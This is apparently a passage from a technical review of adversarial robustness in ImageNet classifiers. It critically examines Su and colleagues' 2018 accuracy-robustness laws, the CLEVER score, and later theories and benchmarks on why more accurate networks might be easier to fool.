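| Inception (2014 to 2016) | v1, v2, v3, v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 69.8%, 73.9%, 78.0%, 80.2%, 80.4% | 224 for v1 and v2, 299 for the rest |
| ResNet-v2 (2016) | 50, 101, 152 | 75.6%, 77.0%, 77.8% | 299 |
| DenseNet (2017) | 121, 169, 161 | 74.9%, 76.1%, 77.6% | 224 |
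| MobileNet (2017) | 0.25, 0.50, 1.0 | 41.5%, 59.1%, 70.9% | 224 |
| NASNet (2017) | NASNet | 82.7% | 331 |

Su and colleagues drew 1,000 photographs at random from the ImageNet validation set and, for each network, left out the ones it misclassified. They attacked the rest in three ways: towards a random wrong label, towards the label the network rated least likely, and towards any wrong label.

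For the ℓ∞ norm, they ran the iterated fast gradient sign method and searched over the budget ε. The example command in the released code takes 50 steps of ε/50 per attempt and starts with a budget of 0.02 of the full pixel range, or about 5 grey levels. The search doubles or halves the budget until one attempt has succeeded and another has failed, and then bisects. For an image that needs between 5 and 10 levels, nine attempts narrow the answer to a range about 0.04 levels wide. For the ℓ2 norm, they used the Carlini-Wagner attack, with 1,000 steps for each of nine penalty weights in the example command. They divided each ℓ2 norm by the number of pixels to allow for different input sizes. This division itself steepens the decline, because the newer networks tend to take larger images.

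Both attacks succeeded on nearly every image for every network, so failures barely affect the averages. In some settings, though, the success rate was useless as a measure of robustness. The Carlini-Wagner attack can require the target's logit to exceed all others by a fixed margin. With a margin of 40, it failed on almost every image for MobileNet-0.50, one of the easiest of the 18 networks to fool. Networks differ in the range of their logits, so some may be unable to produce a margin that is common in others.

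### CLEVER, a lower bound estimated from samples

The third measurement involved no attack. CLEVER, short for Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, starts from a bound that can be proved. Let g(x) = f_c(x) − f_t(x) be the lead of the current label c over a target label t, and let L be the largest norm that the gradient of g reaches anywhere within a distance R of the image. As with a Lipschitz certificate, but using only the surroundings of this one image, no perturbation smaller than

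min(g(x) / L, R)

can produce the target label. For ℓ2 distances L is the largest ℓ2 norm of the gradient, and for ℓ∞ distances it is the largest sum of the gradient's absolute entries.

The one-pixel example from the DeepFool discussion shows how the radius R affects the bound. The lead is 9 − p², the image is at p = 1, and the boundary is at p = 3, a distance of 2. The lead at the image is 8, and the slope at p has size 2|p|. With R = 1, the slope is at most 4 and the ratio of lead to slope is 2, but the bound is capped at R, so it is 1. With R = 2, the slope reaches 6 and the bound is 1.33. With R = 5, the slope reaches 12 and the bound drops to 0.67. All three are valid lower bounds, and the widest radius gives the loosest.

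A local bound can be much tighter than one built from the constants of whole layers. But computing even a local constant exactly is NP-complete, as *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) notes, so CLEVER estimates it:

1. Pick 1,024 random points within distance R of the image and compute the gradient of g at each.
2. Keep the largest gradient norm.
3. Do this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
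4. Fit a probability distribution to the maxima and take its upper end-point as L.
5. Divide the lead by L, and cap the result at R.

The fourth step relies on extreme value theory. If the maximum of many independent samples settles into any distribution as the batches grow, after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The reverse Weibull family is the one with a finite upper end, which suits a gradient whose norm is bounded. It has the form

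G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^k) for y below a,

where G(y) is the probability that a batch's maximum is at most y, b and k set the spread and shape, and a is the end-point. Fitting the curve gives an estimate of a that can lie beyond every sampled value.

Computing the score for one image and one target label takes 512,000 gradients, so Su and colleagues computed scores for only 100 of their 1,000 photographs, and only for chosen targets. An untargeted score would require repeating the computation for all 999 wrong labels.

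*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that the sampled maxima passed a goodness-of-fit test for a reverse Weibull distribution on nearly every image. The test covers only the regions the samples reach, so it supports the score less than it may seem to. The experiments sampled from a ball of radius R = 5 around each image, on the 0 to 1 scale. In 150,528 dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies just under its surface, so nearly every random point is about 5 away from the image, in a direction with hardly any component towards the decision boundary. A successful attack moves perhaps a tenth as far, in a chosen direction. If the network is steeper along that path than at the random points, the samples will miss the steeper slope, making L too small and the score too large.

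This did happen for some images. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* compared CLEVER with the Carlini-Wagner attack on 100 ImageNet photographs, with random targets:

| Network | Mean ℓ2 norm found by the attack | Mean CLEVER score | Images whose score exceeded the attack's perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
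| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |

A lower bound can't exceed the size of a perturbation that works, so the score is certainly wrong for 23% of the Inception-v3 images, though usually by a fairly small amount. It may also be wrong for other images where the attack found a perturbation much larger than the minimum. Judged by the means, ResNet-50 is the most robust of the three networks under the attack but the least robust under CLEVER.

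### The argument over gradient masking

Goodfellow objected that CLEVER estimates a bound without guaranteeing it, and built a network on which the estimate fails. The network is an ordinary classifier preceded by a step that rounds every pixel value up to the next of 255 levels. Image files have about that many levels anyway, so the classifier works as before and is just as easy to fool. But its output is flat between levels, so almost every sampled gradient is zero and the CLEVER score goes to its maximum. The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions that jump, but replacing each jump with a very steep ramp satisfies the theory and still leaves nearly all the sampled gradients at zero. Goodfellow added that saturated units in a network can have the same effect through numerical rounding, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural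 Networks* (2018) accepted the objection and described CLEVER as having a soundness problem.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is a tool for designers who can see inside their own network and can therefore compute gradients as if the rounding step were absent. They tried this on DenseNet-121, for which the attack needed a mean ℓ2 norm of 0.528 with random targets. The score was 0.356 for the unmodified network, 0.262 with colours reduced to three bits per channel, and 0.278 with JPEG compression, so neither step inflated it any longer. This answers the rounding example but not the complaint about silent failure, since the user has to know which layer to bypass.

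One paper, *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022), checked CLEVER's estimates of L against a method with guaranteed error bounds, on networks far smaller than any ImageNet classifier. The estimates were about 1% too low on average. At one point in the training of one network, however, the estimate was about 127, while at every other point it was below 4, and the guaranteed method showed that the high value was an error.

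The 18 networks of 2018 were all ordinary classifiers with no added defence, so deliberate masking is not much of a worry. Estimation error is a more likely problem.

### The fitted laws

Su and colleagues plotted each measurement against clean accuracy and fitted a straight line in the logarithm of the classification error, which is one minus the accuracy. For random targets they obtained

ℓ∞ norm = [2.9 ln(error) + 6.2] × 10⁻²

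ℓ2 norm per pixel = [1.1 ln(error) + 2.1] × 10⁻⁵

CLEVER score = [4.6 ln(error) + 12.5] × 10⁻⁶.

AlexNet's error is 0.431, whose logarithm is −0.842. The first law gives 6.2 − 2.44 = 3.76 hundredths, which is an ℓ∞ norm of 0.0376, or 9.6 grey levels. NASNet's error is 0.173, whose logarithm is −1.754, so the same law gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.0111, or 2.8 grey levels.

| Measurement | AlexNet | NASNet | Change when the error halves | Accuracy at which the line reaches zero |
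| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞ norm | 0.0376 | 0.0111 | −0.0201 | 88.2% |
| ℓ2 norm per pixel | 11.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | −7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 85.2% |
| CLEVER score | 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ | −3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 93.4% |

According to the fitted lines, the perturbation needed to change a photograph's label to a random one shrank by a factor of 3.4 in the ℓ∞ norm between the 2012 network and the 2017 one, and by a factor of about 7 in the ℓ2 norm per pixel. The second factor is uncertain because the published coefficients have only two digits, and rounding alone could put NASNet's ℓ2 value anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.1 × 10⁻⁶.

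Each halving of the error subtracts a fixed amount from the distortion, which in the ℓ∞ case is 2.9 × ln 2 = 2.01 hundredths. Su and colleagues describe this as roughly 60% of AlexNet's distortion. Starting from AlexNet, the first halving would give an accuracy of 78.5% and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.0175. The second would give 89.2% and −0.0026, which is impossible because a norm can't be negative.

The ℓ∞ line reaches zero at 11.8% error and the ℓ2 line at 14.8%. Allowing for rounding, the crossing points are at 87.6% to 88.8% accuracy for ℓ∞ and 83% to 87% for ℓ2. The best ImageNet models have since reached about 90%, and changing one of their correct labels still requires some perturbation. So the laws can't hold as extrapolations, however well they fit between 57% and 83%. Su and colleagues used them to warn that classifiers with very low error would be highly vulnerable, but they had no measurements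 in that range.

*On The Uncertainty Principle of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reprints the three plots to support a theoretical trade-off and describes both the ℓ2 norm and the CLEVER score as per-pixel figures. If so, they are in the same unit, and the estimated lower bound is above the attack's upper bound at every accuracy beyond about 73%. For NASNet the lower bound is 4.4 and the upper bound is 1.7, and rounding can't explain a gap that wide. Perhaps the straight lines fit badly at high accuracy. Otherwise the score was no longer a lower bound for the most accurate networks, as was the case for a good share of the Inception-v3 images. Either way, the CLEVER results agree with the attacks on the direction of the trend but are weak evidence of its steepness.

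### A line through six models

Su and colleagues fitted their lines to six of the 18 networks: AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-v2-152, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet. These six form the Pareto frontier, meaning no other network in the set beats any of them on both accuracy and robustness.

A frontier of this kind slopes downwards whatever the data look like. If one network on it is more accurate than another, it has to be less robust, or the other would not be on the frontier. If the 18 networks' robustness were random and unrelated to their accuracy, the frontier would still slope downwards, and it would contain 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/18, or about 3.5, networks on average. It would contain six or more about one time in twelve. The downward slope in itself is therefore no evidence of a trade-off, and the number of networks on the frontier is only weak evidence.

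The frontier shows the best robustness that any of these designs achieved at a given accuracy, and Su and colleagues recommended that designers compare new networks against it. Showing how robustness usually changes as accuracy rises would require a fit to all 18 models, but every fit in the paper is to the frontier.

The networks off the frontier don't follow the law, and their low accuracy evidently didn't make them more robust. MobileNet-0.50 has an accuracy of 59.1%, close to AlexNet's, and the ℓ∞ law would give it a perturbation of about 9 grey levels, but it was among the most vulnerable networks on every measure. MobileNet-0.25 was the least accurate of all, at 41.5%, and it was also less robust than AlexNet.

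The MobileNet measurements may be flawed. The full names of the two small models are MobileNet-0.25-128 and MobileNet-0.50-160, and the last number in a MobileNet name is the input resolution the network was trained for. The paper lists 128 and 160 as numbers of layers, and the released code lists an input size of 224 for both models. If Su and colleagues ran the two networks on larger images than they were trained on, that may have affected the networks' measured robustness.

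Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, the deeper networks were slightly more robust in the ℓ∞ norm and mostly more accurate, contrary to the overall finding that more accurate models are less robust. Accuracy rose from 75.6% for the 50-layer ResNet to 77.8% for the 152-layer one, and from 69.8% to 80.4% across the Inception networks.

The decline therefore comes from differences between families, above all from AlexNet and the two VGG networks, which are the most robust networks on the frontier. Su and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more than size. AlexNet, the most robust network, has about 60 million parameters, roughly as many as the less robust ResNet with 152 layers. They also found that most perturbed images made for one network fooled only other networks in the same family, except those made on VGG networks, which also fooled other families. If networks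 in a family behave so much alike, the 18 networks are closer to seven observations, and the older families differ from the newer ones in many ways besides accuracy.

### Random targets and the nearest label

All of these laws describe distances for targeted attacks, with random or least-likely classes as the targets. Su and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks but published no fits for them, so the trend they reported is not strictly a trend in the minimal adversarial perturbation.

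The distinction matters because the ratio between the two distances varies from one network to the next. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* also attacked its three ImageNet networks towards the second most likely label, which is usually the easiest target and so comes closest to an untargeted attack. The mean ℓ2 norms were 0.287 for Inception-v3, 0.212 for ResNet-50 and 0.190 for MobileNet. Inception-v3 was therefore the most robust of the three, even though it had needed the smallest perturbations with random targets. A random label took 2.1 times the perturbation of the second most likely one for Inception-v3 and about 3.1 times for the other two. Three networks and 100 images are a small sample, but they show that a ranking by random targets need not carry over to the nearest label.

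For least-likely targets, the fitted ℓ2 law was [1.5 ln(error) + 2.7] × 10⁻⁵. It gives 14.4 × 10⁻⁶ for AlexNet, somewhat more than for random targets, as expected, since the least likely label should be harder to reach. For NASNet, however, it gives 0.7 × 10⁻⁶, less than half the figure for random targets. Rounded coefficients can account for this, but they also mean that the ℓ2 laws give only a rough estimate for NASNet.

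### The 327 photographs that every network got right

The more accurate networks kept more of the difficult photographs in their test sets, which could by itself make them look less robust. But robustness still declined with accuracy when Su and colleagues repeated the random-target attacks on the 327 photographs that all 18 networks labelled correctly, so difficult photographs do not explain why the newer networks on the frontier looked less robust. The ℓ2 law became [9.0 ln(error) + 17.3] × 10⁻⁶, which gives 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ for AlexNet and 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ for NASNet, a factor of 6.4. The check is less informative for the ℓ∞ norm, because the printed formula, [4.3 ln(error) + 8.5] × 10⁻², is identical to the one for least-likely targets on the full set. Two separate fits are unlikely to agree on every digit, so one of the formulas may be a copying error.

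### When the wrong label is not really wrong

*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017) argued that the usual tests underestimate robustness. Stock and Cisse took photographs from 20 ImageNet categories and attacked a ResNet-101 with up to ten small gradient steps, each of 0.001 on the network's input scale. Accuracy fell from 77.3% to 8.0%. They showed each altered picture, with the network's new label, to five paid workers and asked whether the label was relevant to the image. The workers agreed with 22% of the labels. Counting a label as correct if at least four of the five workers accepted it lowered the error on the altered pictures from 92% to 77%.

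Many ImageNet photographs contain more than one thing, and some of the 1,000 categories overlap. A picture of an aeroplane labelled "airliner" also shows a wing, and "wing" is another label. A tiny perturbation that changes the prediction from "airliner" to "wing" therefore causes only a minor mistake. If accurate networks separate closely related categories more finely, their decision boundaries may lie closer to the photographs for a reason that has little to do with fragility.

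Su and colleagues answered that the two papers use "robustness" in different senses. Stock and Cisse had measured how people judge the new labels, for 20 categories and one attack strength, whereas Su and colleagues had studied the size of the perturbation. They also pointed to their attacks that targeted the least likely label. WordNet, the dictionary from which ImageNet takes its categories, arranges nouns in a hierarchy, and closely related nouns have fewer links between them. For 1,000 photographs, 96.6% of the labels that Inception-v1 ranked least likely were more than five links from the true label. The decline in robustness appeared with these targets too, so confusion between related categories can't have produced it.

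They nevertheless thought that the two findings might fit together. A network that learns to tell one breed of dog from another becomes more accurate, and the sensitivity this requires may also let a smaller perturbation change its answer. Neither paper tested this conjecture. The WordNet check also covers only the least likely labels. A minimal untargeted perturbation leads to the nearest label, which may well be another breed of dog, so Stock and Cisse's objection still largely applies to untargeted perturbations.

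## 2018 to 2021: theories of why accuracy and robustness might conflict

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* cites a theorem from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) as the technical explanation of the downward trend it found across 18 existing networks. The theorem, however, is about the most accurate classifier possible for a given kind of data. Either claim could be true without the other, and most of the theories from these years bear on only one of them.

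### One reliable feature and ten thousand weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues designed artificial data simple enough to analyse exactly. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a list of numbers, called features, that stand in for pixels. The first feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. An attacker may change every feature by up to ε, which limits the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm to ε.

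With d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier has to use the weak features to exceed 95% accuracy. If the attacker shifts each of them by 0.06 towards the wrong label, the mean of their average becomes −0.03, and a classifier that relies on it is wrong 99.9% of the time.

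Tsipras and colleagues proved that when ε is at least 2η, any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. The reliable feature is wrong on 5% of ordinary examples, where it usually conflicts with the weak features. To reach 99% clean accuracy, a classifier can follow the reliable feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. Under attack, the 95% of examples whose reliable feature is right turn into conflicts that look the same, so the classifier gets at most a fifth of them right, or 19% of all examples. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the data distribution.

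The theorem applies to the ℓ∞ norm, and the norm matters a great deal here. These are the typical distances to an error for two simple classifiers:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.03 | 3 |
| Reliable feature only | 95% | 1 | 1 |

The more accurate classifier is about 33 times easier to fool under the ℓ∞ norm but three times harder to fool under the ℓ2 norm, because there the attacker has to move 10,000 features at once. If ImageNet resembled this model, more accurate networks would have smaller ℓ∞ distances and larger ℓ2 distances. In the 2018 fits, however, distances fell as accuracy rose under both norms.

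The limit also doesn't constrain classifiers of moderate accuracy. At 90% accuracy, δ is 0.1 and the bound on robust accuracy is 190%, which is above the maximum possible 100%. In this example, accuracy and robustness begin to conflict only at 95% accuracy, the highest that the reliable features can give on their own. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for ImageNet, so the theorem gives no definite prediction for networks with accuracies between 57% and 90%.

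### Features that predict the label but break easily

Several of the same researchers then looked for such features in real photographs in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the true label, and robust if it still does after an attacker perturbs the image within the budget. Standard training rewards every useful feature, robust or not. On their account, an adversarial perturbation often works by changing a useful feature that people can't see.

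Their main experiment trains a network on photographs whose labels all look wrong:

1. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and choose another label, say "cat".
2. Perturb the photograph slightly, so that an ordinary network labels it "cat". A person still sees a dog.
3. Store the perturbed photograph with the label "cat".
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

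If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the ordinary network, the new network should learn nothing useful about real cats. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad categories.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
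| Perturbed, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, every dog gets the same new label, so a network that learned what dogs visibly look like would get ordinary dogs wrong. The new networks still did far better than chance, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the new labels.

Features of this kind can produce a conflict under the ℓ2 norm too. Suppose one feature averages +1 or −1 depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Used alone, they give accuracies of 84% and 98%. The second feature is more accurate but fragile, because an ℓ2 change of about 0.1 is enough to reverse it. A network's minimal perturbations would shrink if it became more accurate by learning fragile features, but not if it did so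 by learning robust ones. The theory doesn't predict which kind an ImageNet network gains as its accuracy rises. Fragile features may also reduce accuracy on some images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and argues that fragile features mislead the standard models.

This account is also hard to apply to minimal perturbations. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked a network and then showed the perturbed images to four copies trained from different random starting points. If a perturbation changes a real feature of the data, the copies should respond to it too. On CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs, a large share of the successful perturbations at small budgets, which they call "adversarial bugs", barely affected the copies. The attacks mainly changed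 shared features only at larger budgets. The smallest perturbation for an image may therefore often exploit a quirk of one network, which the relabelling experiment would not reveal because it used larger perturbations. Crawford and colleagues did not test ImageNet.

### Gradients that grow with the input

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, attributed adversarial vulnerability to the networks instead of the data. Their argument starts from how engineers set a network's weights before training. Engineers draw the weights at random, with a variance inversely proportional to each unit's number of inputs, to keep signals at a steady strength from layer to layer. A unit connected to d pixel values then has weights of typical size 1/√d.

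For this single unit, the gradient is the list of weights. Its ℓ2 norm is √(d × 1/d) = 1 for any d, and the sum of the absolute values of its entries is about d × 1/√d = √d. Dividing the logit gap by the ℓ2 norm gives a first-order ℓ2 distance that doesn't depend on d, while dividing it by the sum gives a first-order ℓ∞ distance that shrinks as 1/√d. RMS distortion also shrinks as 1/√d.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same scaling holds for a wide class of deep networks, including convolutional ones. They assumed that the weights are independent and random, with the usual variance, and that half of the inputs to the ReLU operation are negative and therefore set to zero. These assumptions describe a network before training. The theorems do not cover residual connections, the shortcuts between layers that define the ResNet family.

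To test whether the scaling holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels on a side by copying pixels, and trained similar networks at each size. The sum of absolute gradient entries still grew in proportion to √d, and the networks became easier to fool under the ℓ∞ norm, while their accuracy stayed the same. A second test, using ImageNet photographs grouped into 12 categories and shrunk to several sizes, showed much the same dependence on size.

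This allows a rough prediction for the 2018 survey. AlexNet takes images 227 pixels wide and NASNet takes images 331 pixels wide, so with equal logit gaps the ℓ∞ distance should shrink by a factor of 331/227, or 1.46, and the ℓ2 norm per pixel by a factor of 2.1. In the survey's fits, the ℓ∞ distance fell by a factor of 3.4 and the ℓ2 norm per pixel by about 7. Input size could account for part of the decline, but something else must have caused the rest.

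Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed a more direct link between fragility and accuracy. When they kept training a network after its training loss had reached its minimum, its test accuracy still rose slightly, but its gradients on test images grew considerably and it became less robust.

Other theorems derive fragility from high dimension alone. If images were spread evenly enough through the space of possible pixel values, almost every image would lie near any boundary that splits the space into sizeable parts. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found that natural image classes are concentrated in small regions, so the assumption fails for real photographs and the theory is inconclusive.

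### How far apart the classes are

Accuracy and robustness would have to conflict if photographs of different categories were so close together that no decision boundary could be far enough from both. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured these distances under the ℓ∞ norm in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). For each photograph in Restricted ImageNet, they found the nearest training photograph with a different label. Apart from three pairs of duplicates with conflicting labels and two very noisy images, the smallest distance was 0.180 (46 grey levels) between training photographs and 0.224 (57 grey levels) between a test photograph and a training one. The usual attack budget on this dataset is 0.005, or about 1.3 grey levels.

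They then proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if the classes are separated. If any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can give each input the label of the nearest image. An image of a dog is at distance 0 from the dog class and at least 2r from every other class. After a perturbation smaller than r, it is still less than r from the dog class and more than r from every other class, so its label stays the same. With 2r = 0.180, every minimal perturbation for this classifier would be at least r = 0.090, or about 23 grey levels, whereas Carlini and Wagner needed about one level on Inception-v3.

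Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, but their measurements support a weaker claim. Two photographs 46 levels apart under the ℓ∞ norm need differ by that much at only one pixel value, and almost any two photographs do, including two of the same dog. Finite samples are also a poor guide to whether whole classes are separated. In a sample of 10,000 examples of each label from the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, with the numbers used above, even the closest pair with different labels will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some weak feature, while the attack budget is 0.06. These data would easily pass the separation test, although they provably force a trade-off.

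Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns all possible images while they measured only a sample, but they argue that any closer pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. However, their classifier requires knowing every possible image of each class, which a network has to infer from examples. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that a network may need to be exponentially large to classify perturbed test images correctly, even when the classes are well separated and a linear classifier gets every unaltered image right.

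Yang and colleagues attribute the accuracy lost in adversarial training, which *VanillaBench* (2026) still finds substantial, to training methods that generalise poorly. When they added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to adversarial training on images of house numbers, clean accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.1% and robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. The original network had therefore not reached a limit where improving one required reducing the other.

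### The best possible classifier and the networks people built

Accuracy and robustness trade off in theory if no single classifier can achieve both the highest possible clean accuracy and the highest possible robust accuracy. Whether this trade-off exists depends only on the data, the norm and the perturbation budget. Any tendency for robustness to fall as accuracy rises among trained networks also depends on their designs, input sizes and training.

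On the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, robustness can improve with accuracy across a series of classifiers even though the most accurate classifier is certain to be fragile. A classifier could copy the reliable feature on some inputs and guess at random between the two labels on the rest. Its accuracy would be 59% if it guessed on 80% of inputs and 90.5% if it guessed on 10%. An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can't reverse the reliable feature, so robust accuracy rises in step with clean accuracy. A series of such classifiers would cover nearly the whole range of accuracy from AlexNet to the best current networks.

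Networks can also be fragile when accuracy and robustness do not conflict. Ilyas and colleagues describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training finds an accurate, fragile one. Tsipras and colleagues note that on real benchmarks, too, current networks may get their accuracy from fragile features even if a perfect classifier exists. On the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, networks grew more fragile for a reason unrelated to accuracy.

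*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes a proof that, as the perturbation budget shrinks to zero, the ideal adversarially trained classifier approaches one with the highest possible clean accuracy. A conflict between accuracy and robustness at a large budget may therefore be negligible at a tenth of a grey level, though how small the budget must be for this depends on the data.

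*On The Uncertainty Principle of Neural Networks* calls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness intrinsic to neural networks, by analogy with the limit in quantum physics on knowing a particle's position and momentum at once. The paper treats the network's loss as a wave function and derives a lower limit on the product of two spreads. The derivation doesn't involve accuracy, so the same inequality would hold for a network that was both accurate and robust. The paper's experiments only partly support the claim. Between the first and fiftieth pass through the training data, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 rose from 70% to 87% clean accuracy while its robust accuracy fell from 11% to 1%. On handwritten digits, a ResNet improved on both, from 98.7% to 99.6% clean and from 91% to 98% robust.

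### Why larger networks might do better

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gave a reason to expect robustness to improve with size. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of values in each, and p the number of parameters, the adjustable weights of a network. They proved that if a model fits noisy training labels more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of

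√(nd/p).

When a model has as many parameters as training examples, the lower bound on its Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input, is √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For a 224-pixel image, that is 388, in units where a typical input has a norm of about 1. Lowering this bound to 1 takes nd parameters, where n is the number of examples. Fitting the data smoothly therefore takes d times as many parameters as fitting them without requiring smoothness.

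The proof assumes isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes any function with a small Lipschitz constant L take nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Such a function therefore has a probability of at most about exp(−nd/L²) of fitting n partly random labels. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions. For at least one of them to have a fair chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

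The theorem assumes noisy labels and weights that are not extremely large. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on weights for two-layer networks, though its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke had already constructed three-layer networks with huge weights that violate the law.

A Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere, so a large one doesn't prove that typical photographs lie near a decision boundary. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the result for the average ℓ2 distance to the boundary. Under similar assumptions, this distance is at most on the order of √(p/(nd)) for a classifier that fits its training data too closely. Ten times as many parameters raise the bound by a factor of about 3.2, and ten times as much training data lower it by the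 same factor. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the measured distance and test accuracy both grew as fully connected networks were widened to 2,048 units per layer. Those networks were only about 50% accurate, which is far from ImageNet conditions.

Bubeck and Sellke also estimated how many parameters a robust ImageNet model would need, though they called the estimate highly speculative. They took 14 million images with 200,000 values each, guessed that the images vary in about a hundredth as many dimensions, and arrived at 10 to 100 billion parameters. Most ImageNet networks train on only 1.28 million of those images, which lowers the estimate to about 2.6 billion. Bubeck and Sellke also mention a published estimate that ImageNet has an effective dimension of about 40. With 1.28 million images, that gives 51 million parameters, fewer than AlexNet had in 2012. The law implies that robustness requires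 larger models, but it gives little indication of how large.

Size is also not sufficient for robustness. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) notes work in which random-features models, which train only their last layer, remained fragile however large they were. AlexNet and the 152-layer ResNet have about the same number of parameters, so the law of robustness does not explain the gap in robustness between them. The law fits the 2018 results better within a single model family, where robustness under the ℓ∞ norm rose slightly with depth.

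## 2019 to 2021: the same architecture under different training

When two networks differ in both design and training, a gap in robustness between them could come from either. *ROBIC*, the 2021 benchmark by Maho and colleagues, allows a more direct comparison because its 16 ImageNet models include three copies of ResNet-50 and four small EfficientNets, a family from 2019. The copies differ mainly in their training. All 16 models took images 224 pixels wide, so input resolution, which varied in the 2018 survey, can't explain differences in their robustness.

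### The half-distortion

Maho and colleagues measure the RMS distortion of an image file, in which every pixel value is a whole grey level. They argue that an attacker can publish a file but has no access to the array of real numbers that a model computes from it. They round once, at the end, for white-box attacks, using the gradient-guided method of Bonnet and colleagues, but found that rounding after every step worked better for black-box attacks.

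They noticed that accuracy fell with distortion in much the same way for every model and attack. If η(D) is the share of images still labelled correctly when the attacker may use an RMS distortion of up to D, then approximately

η(D) = η(0) × e^(−λD),

where η(0) is clean accuracy and λ sets how fast accuracy falls. On average this curve accounted for 99% of the variation in the measurements. Like a radioactive substance, a model then has a half-life, which Maho and colleagues call the half-distortion. It is the distortion that halves clean accuracy, and it equals 0.693/λ.

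AlexNet had a clean accuracy of 56.8% and a half-distortion of 0.19 grey levels, so its λ is 0.693/0.19, or 3.65 per level. Its accuracy falls to 28.4% at 0.19 levels, 14.2% at 0.38 and 7.1% at 0.57.

The half-distortion is the median distance among only the images that a model labels correctly, which affects the comparison between AlexNet and the ResNet-50 from torchvision, a widely used library of trained models. This ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 77.9% and a half-distortion of 0.10 levels. On the fitted curves, both networks have an accuracy of about 39% at 0.10 levels, but ResNet-50 is more accurate at smaller distortions and AlexNet at larger ones. If misclassified images counted as zero, the order of the two networks would reverse, with a median distance of 0.035 levels for AlexNet and 0.064 for ResNet-50.

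### The white-box attack

The benchmark needed an attack that gets close to the minimum with few gradient computations. Maho and colleagues adapted boundary projection, the attack that Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Walking on the Edge*. It works as follows:

1. Starting from the original image, take steps that make the correct label less likely, each longer than the last, until the label changes.
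2. While the label is wrong, choose a slightly smaller distortion and move along the boundary, at right angles to the gradient, to the nearest point with that distortion.
3. If the correct label returns, follow the gradient back across the boundary to a slightly larger distortion.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with ever smaller changes in distortion until the budget of gradient computations runs out.

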